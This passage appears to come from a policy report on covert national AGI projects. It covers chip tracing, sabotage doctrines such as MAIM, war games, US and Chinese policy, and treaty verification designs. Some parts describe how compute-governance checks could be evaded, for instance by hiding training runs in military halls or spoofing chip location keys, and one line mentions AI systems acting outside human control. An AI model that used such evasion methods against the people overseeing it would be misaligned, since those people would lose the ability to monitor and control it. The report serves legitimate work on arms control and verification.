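### Chips

Counting chips helps limit how large a hidden project could be. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten consider, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China with no named owner, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

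A million chips is roughly the size of OpenAI's whole site at Abilene. Hiding that many in one place would be very difficult, because they would need as much electricity as a city, but someone could scatter them. Improvements in distributed training increasingly let many small sites work as one. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is also narrow, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and three firms make the special memory they need.

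The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its Plan A describes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group expects the two countries to be able to find 98.5% of existing chips by checking the size and power use of data centres and the chip manufacturers' customer records. The group estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the deal.

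This estimate assumes a deal and a competent American government, so it is too high for an outsider who has neither. Without a deal, Huawei has no reason to show its customer records to American investigators. Even 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, though that is well below Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit of a million.

It is unclear whether 300,000 chips would be dangerous. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, assuming it didn't learn better methods from everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so a hidden site that is harmless now could become dangerous without adding chips.

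### Secret work inside known data centres

A secret project can run inside a publicly known data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres and unreported use of known ones as separate problems. Searches for buildings and missing chips address only the first. A government could take over a tenth of a well-known site, whose owner, cooling towers and power supply are all on public record, without any change visible from outside.

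This is probably the easiest way for a major power to run a secret project, and open sources are almost useless against it. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to six other methods. Three of the six need either security features in the chips or devices attached to the chips, so they require the host's consent. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence gathering. Intelligence agencies can work without consent, by intercepting communications or breaking into networks, but the public seldom learns what they find.

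### Staff and whistleblowers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past programmes for weapons of mass destruction, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. The paper therefore suggests that agencies start with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden research, and use informants and intercepted communications to find hidden projects.

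*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which discusses companies that might automate their research in secret, notes that a leak becomes more likely as more people know about a project. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of telling an outsider, a project with 100 staff would have a 39% chance of a leak over five years, and one with 1,000 staff would have a 99% chance.

The Soviet case suggests that the true rate can be far lower. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. With an average staff of 20,000, that is one such defection in 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have less than a 2% chance of exposure over five years. The rate for AI projects is probably higher, because AI researchers today travel, change employers and use networks that foreign hackers can reach. But a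 determined government could restrict all of that.

Whistleblowers can also face danger. Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 past cases and found that four whistleblowers, or 13%, had received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Many had motives besides morality, which suggests that rewards and protection could persuade more people to come forward. The study covers only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many others knew something and kept quiet. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes because they need no new technology, but call the programmes' effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are.

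No study gives a single probability that outsiders would notice a covert AGI project. For a new site with 100,000 chips and 1,000 staff, the 60% in the example above seems reasonable, perhaps low. For 100 trusted people using part of a known data centre, 20% is probably too high.

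## Strategy papers and exercises on competition between national projects

A government deciding how to respond to a rival's AGI project would probably have to guess, because it might not know how advanced the project was or whether the rival's armed forces controlled it. Several strategy papers published since 2024 propose ways to manage that situation. They differ mainly on whether a country is safer if it wins the race to AGI, can wreck a rival's attempt, or can cope with coming second.

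### Acting on a belief about a rival's project

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published one of the first overviews in February 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a Senate subcommittee the next month. The five problems are:

- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that also destroys the victim's ability to strike back
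- a slower shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI
- help for non-experts who want to build dangerous weapons
- AI systems that act outside human control
- instability caused by the race itself

Like Rendall and colleagues, Mitre warned that mistaken beliefs about a rival could lead to a first strike. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre also said that easing one problem can worsen another. For example, putting a model on a classified network would keep it away from amateurs but also stop foreign governments from seeing what it was for.

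Military ties matter as evidence of intentions. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND discusses preventive attacks, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress before the rival becomes too strong. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power plants, the models or the researchers. Mueller also suggests that China might choose not to attack because it would prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, steal the results and put them to use faster. Chinese leaders might also hold back because they doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

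That doubt would weaken as American developers moved closer to the state. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that eight companies have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, one more than Noury listed. The government has also written a confidential framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the framework secretly gives the government priority access. A Chinese official could point to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms as a sign that the companies are still independent, but a colleague could answer that the government punished Anthropic for refusing.

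### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI, MeriTalk reported. This was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority. It also proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, so the government might have mainly bought from private companies rather than run its own laboratory.

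The best argument for the plan is that a wide lead gives the leader time to be careful. The model by Armstrong and colleagues also implies this if hostility stays the same, but hostility would probably change if Congress announced a race. Critics also objected that the commission gave little evidence that China had a comparable programme.

The need for money is a weaker argument for a state programme than it was in the 1940s. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of today's economy would be about $125 billion a year, less than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. A state programme would mainly add secrecy, legal powers and an openly declared national purpose.

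Hendrycks and colleagues think the project's declared purpose would be dangerous. They picture a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, a large share of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily find it and missiles could reach it. If China did not act against the compound, it would have to accept either permanent American dominance or an American loss of control over the AI. The first Manhattan Project did not have this problem, because Germany and Japan knew little about it and could not have bombed New Mexico.

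### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who runs a safety research group, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, threatens every other state, because it could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate the others. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it finished, and a state that expects this has no reason to start one.

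They arrange the possible attacks on a ladder:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and get into its staff's devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly degrade training runs, make chips fail more often or steal the model.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or saboteurs physically destroy the same targets.
5. The attacker hits many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

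Hendrycks and colleagues expect the most severe steps on the escalation ladder to be unnecessary. As an example of the milder steps, they cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Stuxnet is a mixed precedent, because Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

For threats like these to prevent a race, at least four conditions have to hold: detection, attribution, reachable targets and restraint.

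*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that detecting a dangerous project in time to act is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal assumes. Satellite images do not show what a data centre's chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spying instead, and say that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. That may be true, but a project that had moved onto classified networks would be harder to watch, so detection is probably weakest for the military projects that rivals would fear most.

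Attribution is a problem for both attacker and defender. The threat of sabotage can deter a developer's government only if that government knows that somebody will attack and why. But covert sabotage works because training runs often go wrong anyway, and engineers who mistake it for a bug will fix it and carry on. Mueller points out that the defender's threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden.

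Accidental failures could also start a crisis if a government mistook them for sabotage. Suppose, hypothetically, that rivals sabotage 2 of 100 large training runs and that a fifth of the other 98 fail by accident. A government that treated all of the roughly 22 failures as attacks would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

The argument that data centres are reachable targets is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. But destroying a data centre is easier than stopping a country's progress, because developers can copy a trained model to another site and researchers remember their methods. Mueller thinks that crippling America's AI industry would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes. Chinese developers use some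 computing in Malaysia, so an American attack on it would also be an attack on Malaysia.

Attacks of equal size would also hurt the two countries unequally. By Epoch AI's figures, if each destroyed 5% of the world's current computing in the other's territory, the United States would fall from 72% of the current total to 67%, while China would fall from 10% to 5%, losing half its computing. But if each could destroy nearly all of the other's computing, the trailing country would gain most, because the leader's advantage would disappear. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen. The threat of retaliation in kind may therefore deter a trailing state from small attacks more than from large ones.

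Restraint is the most doubtful condition. The attacker has to stop once it has disabled the project, and the victim has to accept the loss without escalating. A state that gives up its bid for superintelligence also has to believe that rivals will leave its ordinary AI industry alone, or it gains nothing by giving up. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse.

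According to Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, mutual sabotage can work only if China prefers risking war to American domination and the United States prefers conceding some AI development to war. The first preference is hard to hold with confidence, because war would be an immediate danger and domination is only a forecast. The Lowy Institute published a bleaker objection, that a race for total supremacy rewards whoever deploys first, even if the system is unfinished and unsafe. Fear of sabotage could increase the pressure to deploy early.

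Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack would then be more likely to escalate. Remote sites would therefore save lives in a war but would also make it easier for a rival to decide to attack them.

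*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so stabilising the practice is better than ignoring it. The argument is convincing as a forecast of spying and low-level sabotage. The claim that the result would be a stable standoff is much less convincing, because such a standoff needs good detection and restraint at the same time.

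### Learning to live with second place

Some critics of the sabotage plan want to reduce the fear of losing the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on the Cold War idea of forces that can survive an attack. It argues that if the United States made its AI industry resilient enough, rivals would gain less by attacking it and American leaders would feel less pressure to win at any cost.

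Fortifying data centres conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on their staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each could still destroy the other. By that reasoning, a fortified data centre looks like preparation for a bid for dominance.

The choice depends largely on how bad second place would be. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House collection, thinks a country with secure nuclear weapons could survive coming second. Like IAPS, he doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, partly because nobody can rehearse such a strike. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Even a vastly better arms industry would not let a country safely invade North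 Korea. Fearon worries more about individuals using AGI to make biological weapons, a danger that gives rival states a reason to cooperate.

If Fearon is right, the arguments for racing and for sabotage are both much weaker, at least between nuclear powers. His reasoning would do little to reassure countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

### One Western project or several

A Manhattan Project would probably replace several competing companies with one state-backed developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether that would be an improvement. Merging would end the race among Western companies and give foreign spies fewer targets.

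The effect on China is less clear. Hadshar and Davidson point out that pooling resources might widen the American lead enough that both sides would feel less pressure to cut corners. Pooling might equally alarm China into speeding up, and bureaucracy could slow the merged project. They conclude that the overall effect is very uncertain but tentatively guess that a single project would be worse, because it would concentrate power.

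That worry is clearest if AGI can do the work of officials, analysts, hackers and eventually soldiers, because whoever ran the only project would control the only supply of such workers. This is close to the danger Gubrud described, of a state that no longer needs people's cooperation. With several projects, no group has that monopoly, and outsiders can compare the developers' behaviour.

Having several projects does not guarantee restraint, however, as the Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to OpenAI showed. Hadshar and Davidson recommend improving both arrangements, for example with rules that would be useful regardless of the number of projects, rather than campaigning to merge the projects.

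### What players did in war games

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise. Players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Adviser, and had to recommend to the president how to respond to reports of a Chinese crash programme.

In the first turn, intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. That is about 16 times China's private AI investment in 2025. In the second, a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked for government support.

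The players did not settle on one policy. Those most afraid of falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act so fast that the government would have to skip its normal procedures. Many of the arguments depended on whether technical claims were true, and players felt the government needed to be able to check those claims itself.

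Players also suggested giving American laboratories money, easier energy rules and access to classified data. These measures, proposed in response to a report that China's project was a state project, would tie American developers more closely to their own government. If real officials took the same steps, Chinese analysts would have new evidence that the American projects were military.

*Intelligence Rising*, a game by a different group, includes the other side. It typically has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China as well as technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that a race usually emerges and that companies often stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally. In some games, governments that think they are losing use military force to stop the leader from deploying its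 AI.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

A game is poor evidence of how likely a war is. In the Paris session, for example, the moderator decided how the embargo affected the odds, so the result partly reflects the designers' beliefs. RAND's exercise is limited in another way, because nobody played China. Girven, also of RAND, says it is meant to help people prepare, not to predict. By then RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. Such games are better for finding out what officials would want to know in a crisis and where their plans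 contradict each other. Players' disagreements are also informative because they are unscripted.

### What the American government has done

American leaders often describe AI as a race. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the United States was racing for "global dominance", according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The plan's 103 recommendations mostly led to ordinary government work, such as model tests, technical standards, grants and purchasing.

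The 2026 defence authorisation law comes closest to a military AGI policy. It requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, which must study possible routes to AGI, assess adversaries' efforts and plan how the armed forces might adopt such systems. The law does not order anyone to build AGI, so it is much nearer to RAND's advice than to the commission's Manhattan Project. AGI also lacks an agreed definition. At a meeting of legislators and experts described in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), participants broadly agreed that the risks were serious but found the concept contested.

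US officials have also shown interest in owning shares of strategic companies. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Pentagon was considering stakes in defence contractors. A stake in an AGI developer would give the state a say as an owner, in addition to its roles as customer and regulator. Even a tiny stake can matter, as when a Chinese state-backed firm bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and got the right to appoint a director. A foreign government would probably see an American stake of that kind as evidence of state control, whatever its purpose.

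President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four commitments: internal controls on dangerous abilities, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an oversight committee on the board. The accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Microsoft's and Palantir's chief executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

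These commitments address accidents and misuse by customers, but do not limit what the companies may sell to armed forces. Trump still presented the accord as part of a race, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." An order signed that day told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence." In the strategy papers, superintelligence is a technology that might justify a missile strike, so a foreign analyst who missed the change could mistake a notice about office software for evidence of a bid for dominance.

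### How China describes its aims

Chinese policy gives much more attention to using AI than to reaching AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. It sets targets for the adoption rate of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for AGI.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never. It also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. A country that was better at adopting AI could therefore gain a lot without reaching AGI first. This makes China's "AI Plus" plan look like a sensible strategy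 in its own right, though it could also be cover for a more ambitious one.

Some Chinese academics see shared interests with the United States. Editors at Fudan University in Shanghai, discussing a report on AGI, were most struck by its argument that both countries want to avoid losing the capacity to determine their own futures. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS wants that channel to cover AGI. It also advises the United States to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Chinese officials can also read this advice, and may give it more weight than the advice about talks.

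### Whether the race is mainly commercial

Funding figures support the view that developers are racing mostly for customers. Even at their maximum value, the four Pentagon agreements of July 2025 would equal less than 0.3% of American private investment in AI that year. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that the first country to reach AGI will win everything, and notes that companies lead development of the most advanced models in both the United States and China.

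Companies also benefit from presenting their competition as a contest between nations. A critique in Lawfare quotes an industry leader and a lobbyist who defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as necessary in the race with China. According to the same critique, a race implies a finish line, which competition in AI does not have.

Commercial motives would not necessarily reassure a rival country, because its planners have to consider what the developer's government could later take or buy. But if companies set the pace, they might respond to safety rules, liability and customers' demands, which would have little effect on a secret army programme.

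### Countries without a leading project

Most countries have no AI developer near the frontier and have to depend on another country's. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, offered partner countries "sovereign" AI built on American technology at the summit in February 2026, while rejecting global governance of AI. The offer could give a country local data centres and useful systems, but American chip controls would still apply, so the country would be less independent than "sovereign" suggests. France is partly an exception because it has Mistral, though Mistral's models trail the leading ones.

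Some of these countries have leverage of their own. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and Malaysia and the UAE have land and power for data centres. The same assets would make them vulnerable in a conflict between the leading powers.

A country without a leading project could also attempt sabotage. Russia, for example, has skilled hackers and nuclear weapons but no AI developer close to the leaders. It might fear domination by the United States or China, and it would have little AI industry to lose if the victim retaliated in kind. Most of the sabotage debate concerns the United States and China, but an understanding between them would not remove the risk of sabotage by a third country.

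## Treaty texts and verification studies

Countries could agree to limit their AGI projects and check that everyone complies, instead of racing or sabotaging each other. The agreement would have to cover military work, which rivals fear most, but the main international rules on AI exclude it.

### What existing rules leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company runs them. If Mistral sold one product to both banks and the French army, the product would not be exclusively military, so the act would cover it and Mistral's duties as its seller, but not the army's use of it.

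Regulators would therefore see only part of a developer's work. Safety-testing a public model would still give some evidence of what the military version can do, since the two probably share most of their training. But their safeguards can differ, as Claude Gov's did from those of the public Claude models.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, was the first binding international treaty on the subject. Article 3 provides that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention", and it also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. The convention can therefore apply to a model when a public hospital uses it but not when a defence ministry does.

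In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI, and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss how to govern it. The Assembly limited both to non-military matters, so neither has a mandate to examine how armies use developers' models.

Governments discuss military AI in separate talks, which have so far produced no binding agreement. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the subject in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call for responsible use. China did not endorse the second summit's document in 2024. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Nearly 60 countries support a separate American declaration on military AI, but China and Russia do not.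 None of these documents limits the development of AGI or provides for inspections.

### Why dual-use technology is hard to limit

The exclusions made these rules easier to adopt, because no government had to open its military work to foreigners. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied when reluctance to allow such access prevents an agreement. They focused on two properties of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

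Two features of a technology affect treaty inspections. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A treaty needs closer inspections if the two uses look alike, and inspectors will learn many things unrelated to the treaty if the technology is widely used.

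| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements possible if inspections are limited |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements possible with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", but a technology can move between corners. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from large, well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to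 limit their missiles. Both sides also had new political reasons to make a deal, so the change in technology probably explains only part of the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, concentrate on what inspectors learn. They argue that a deal has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must give the inspecting state a good enough chance of catching a cheat, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and attack. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these conditions can conflict:

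1. Secret arming costs a state 1 unit a year and has a 10% chance of succeeding. Success is worth 60, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5.
2. A deal saves the two states 20 by preventing an arms race. The inspecting state can offer up to 20 as a reward for compliance. The other state loses the reward if its secret arming succeeds, because success is visible, or if somebody catches it first.
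3. Spies alone have a 10% chance of catching it. Its total chance of losing the reward is 10% + (90% × 10%) = 19%, an expected loss of 3.8. That is less than 5, so it cheats.
4. Inspectors raise the chance of catching it to 50%. The expected loss is now 55% of 20, or 11, so it complies.
5. Suppose the inspectors also learn things that make an attack worth 12 more to their own government. That government will keep the deal only if it keeps 12 of the 20 for itself, which leaves a reward of 8. The expected loss from cheating falls to 4.4, and cheating pays again.

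Inspectors catch cheating equally well in the last two steps. The deal fails in the last step because of what else they see.

Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the information to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which each country could count through spying. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

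### A data centre with public and military users

A data centre might run a public chatbot in one hall and serve a classified network from another. It would fall in the "dead zone" by Vaynman and Volpe's measures, partly because both halls contain the same chips and could swap jobs within a day. AI is also spreading through armed forces and the economy, so an inspector might learn a developer's trade secrets, its customers' data and an army's plans.

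By Coe and Vaynman's argument, inspections also create a physical danger. An inspector who has walked through the building knows where the transformers and cooling pumps are, which would help a government that later decided to sabotage the site. States that take the threat of sabotage more seriously will therefore be less willing to let inspectors in.

A rule that does not depend on the purpose of the work could reduce the first problem. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, would apply equally to a company and an army, so inspectors would not need to know what the model was for. But a ban on using AI to choose targets would require them to examine how officers use the technology.

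A training limit would also not restrict existing models. Generals would find it easier to accept because they could keep their current systems, but it would do little to reassure a rival that mainly feared the use of those systems.

### Three verification designs

Scher and Thiergart consider three tasks: locating chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a safety test used the right model. They assume that well-resourced governments will try to cheat. Many of the tasks have a simple solution that requires a lot of access and a technical one that requires less.

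To locate chips, inspectors can count them and install cameras. Alternatively, a chip can exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. The second method reveals less confidential information, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

For training runs, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the cables between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but a slow one to everything outside. Text answers would fit through the slow connection, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training would not. For safety tests, a protected part of the chip could run only code that both countries had approved, without showing either country the other's secrets.

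Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the technical methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. Coe and Vaynman found that physical access is what states are most reluctant to give, so armies are least likely to accept the methods that are ready now.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a country's declared work is what it claims to be and checking for undeclared work. Three of their six methods involve the host's hardware, and the others are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each method should be able to verify compliance on its own once fully developed, with the others as backup.

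Military secrecy could remove much of that backup. Suppose each of the six methods had an independent 40% chance of detecting a violation. Together they would have a 95% chance. If an army refused the three that involve its hardware, the chance would fall to 78%. If it also kept its staff from talking, only intelligence would remain, at 40%. These numbers are invented, and the real methods would not be fully independent.

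*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and provides a full draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence. It sets four main limits:

- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.
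- Training runs of more than 10²² calculations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10²³ calculations.
- New training runs may not exceed 10²⁴ calculations.

The last limit is strict. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes "systemic risk" and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. According to the draft, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

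At the same efficiency, a large data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ calculations in less than three hours, or over a month using 0.4% of the chips' working time. Occasional visits could not enforce a limit at that level. Inspectors would need almost perfect records of what the chips did, or physical restrictions that made large training runs impractical. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for an easier problem, the use of thousands of chips for several months.

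### What each mechanism can check

Chip records show how many chips a country has and where they are. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its larger clusters, including serial numbers and how the chips are connected. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

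Governments could start keeping such registers now, though they would first have to find the chips that companies have already sold or smuggled. Armies would be reluctant to disclose where their computers are. But military chips come from the same few factories as civilian ones, and inspectors could count them there without entering a base. Armed forces already track weapons by serial number, so they could provide very good records of their chips if they agreed to.

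On-site inspections test whether the register is accurate. They could begin without new technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Military sites are harder to enter, but armies have accepted compromises before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh or X-ray large vehicles leaving certain missile factories without going inside the factories.

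The draft would similarly allow more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. According to its commentary, some countries might find this unfair. The arrangement could also create a loophole, because a government that wanted to hide a training run would have good reason to call the building military.

Chips could keep protected logs of their work, or separate devices could record the data passing between them. Sensors could measure how much power the chips use, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on trusted computers to see whether the declared work accounts for that power. This last method needs a small computing cluster that both countries can guard, and a way to recognise fake work designed to pass the test.

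Most of these devices are not ready, although Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop one type of secure add-on processor and fit it to existing chips in less than two years. If the devices were used on military systems, the host country would worry that they were leaking secrets, and the inspecting country would worry that the host had tampered with them. The draft also mentions chips that its governing council could switch off remotely, which military commanders would not want in a system they needed during a war. A power meter outside the facility's wall would reveal less but be much easier to accept.

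Countries monitor each other remotely with their own satellites, intercepted signals and other tools, which treaties call national technical means. They already do this and need no permission, but these tools seldom show what chips are calculating. The draft borrows a Cold War treaty rule that bars countries from interfering with each other's monitoring or deliberately hiding violations from it.

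Military ties help verification in one way, because intelligence agencies already watch foreign bases closely. But armies have many legitimate reasons to hide things, so it would be hard to prove that a roof or a jammed signal was meant to conceal a training run. A government might also withhold good evidence of cheating to avoid revealing how it got that evidence.

Interviews and whistleblowers can expose secret research as well as hidden chips. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so inspectors could try to track many of them. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could observe. Its presence might prevent mistreatment but would also discourage people from speaking freely.

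Whistleblower programmes could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This would help an engineer at an ordinary company, but someone with a security clearance could still go to prison for giving military secrets to foreigners unless the country also changed its secrecy laws. If a government agreed to hand over its clearance records, they would help inspectors decide whom to interview.

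### One inspection from declaration to finding

Suppose a data centre has chips equivalent to 20,000 H100s. A company uses 18,000 for a public chatbot, and an army uses the other 2,000 in a locked hall on a classified network. The host country has signed the draft treaty and also uses some protections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets countries cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter.

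1. The host declares all 20,000 chips and marks the locked hall as sensitive. It does not say what the army does there.
2. Inspectors put cameras and seals in the public hall. At the locked hall they may only watch the door and read a power meter outside. The 2,000 chips should use about 2 megawatts.
3. For a month the meter shows a steady 3 megawatts. The difference could come from inefficient cooling or about 1,000 undeclared chips, which could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days.
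4. The treaty's technical staff ask for an explanation. The host blames new pumps, but another country reports that its satellites saw unexplained deliveries of equipment.
5. The treaty's governing council orders a challenge inspection. The host must give access within 24 hours to a team that it and the other country have both approved. In the meantime, officials may search vehicles leaving the site.
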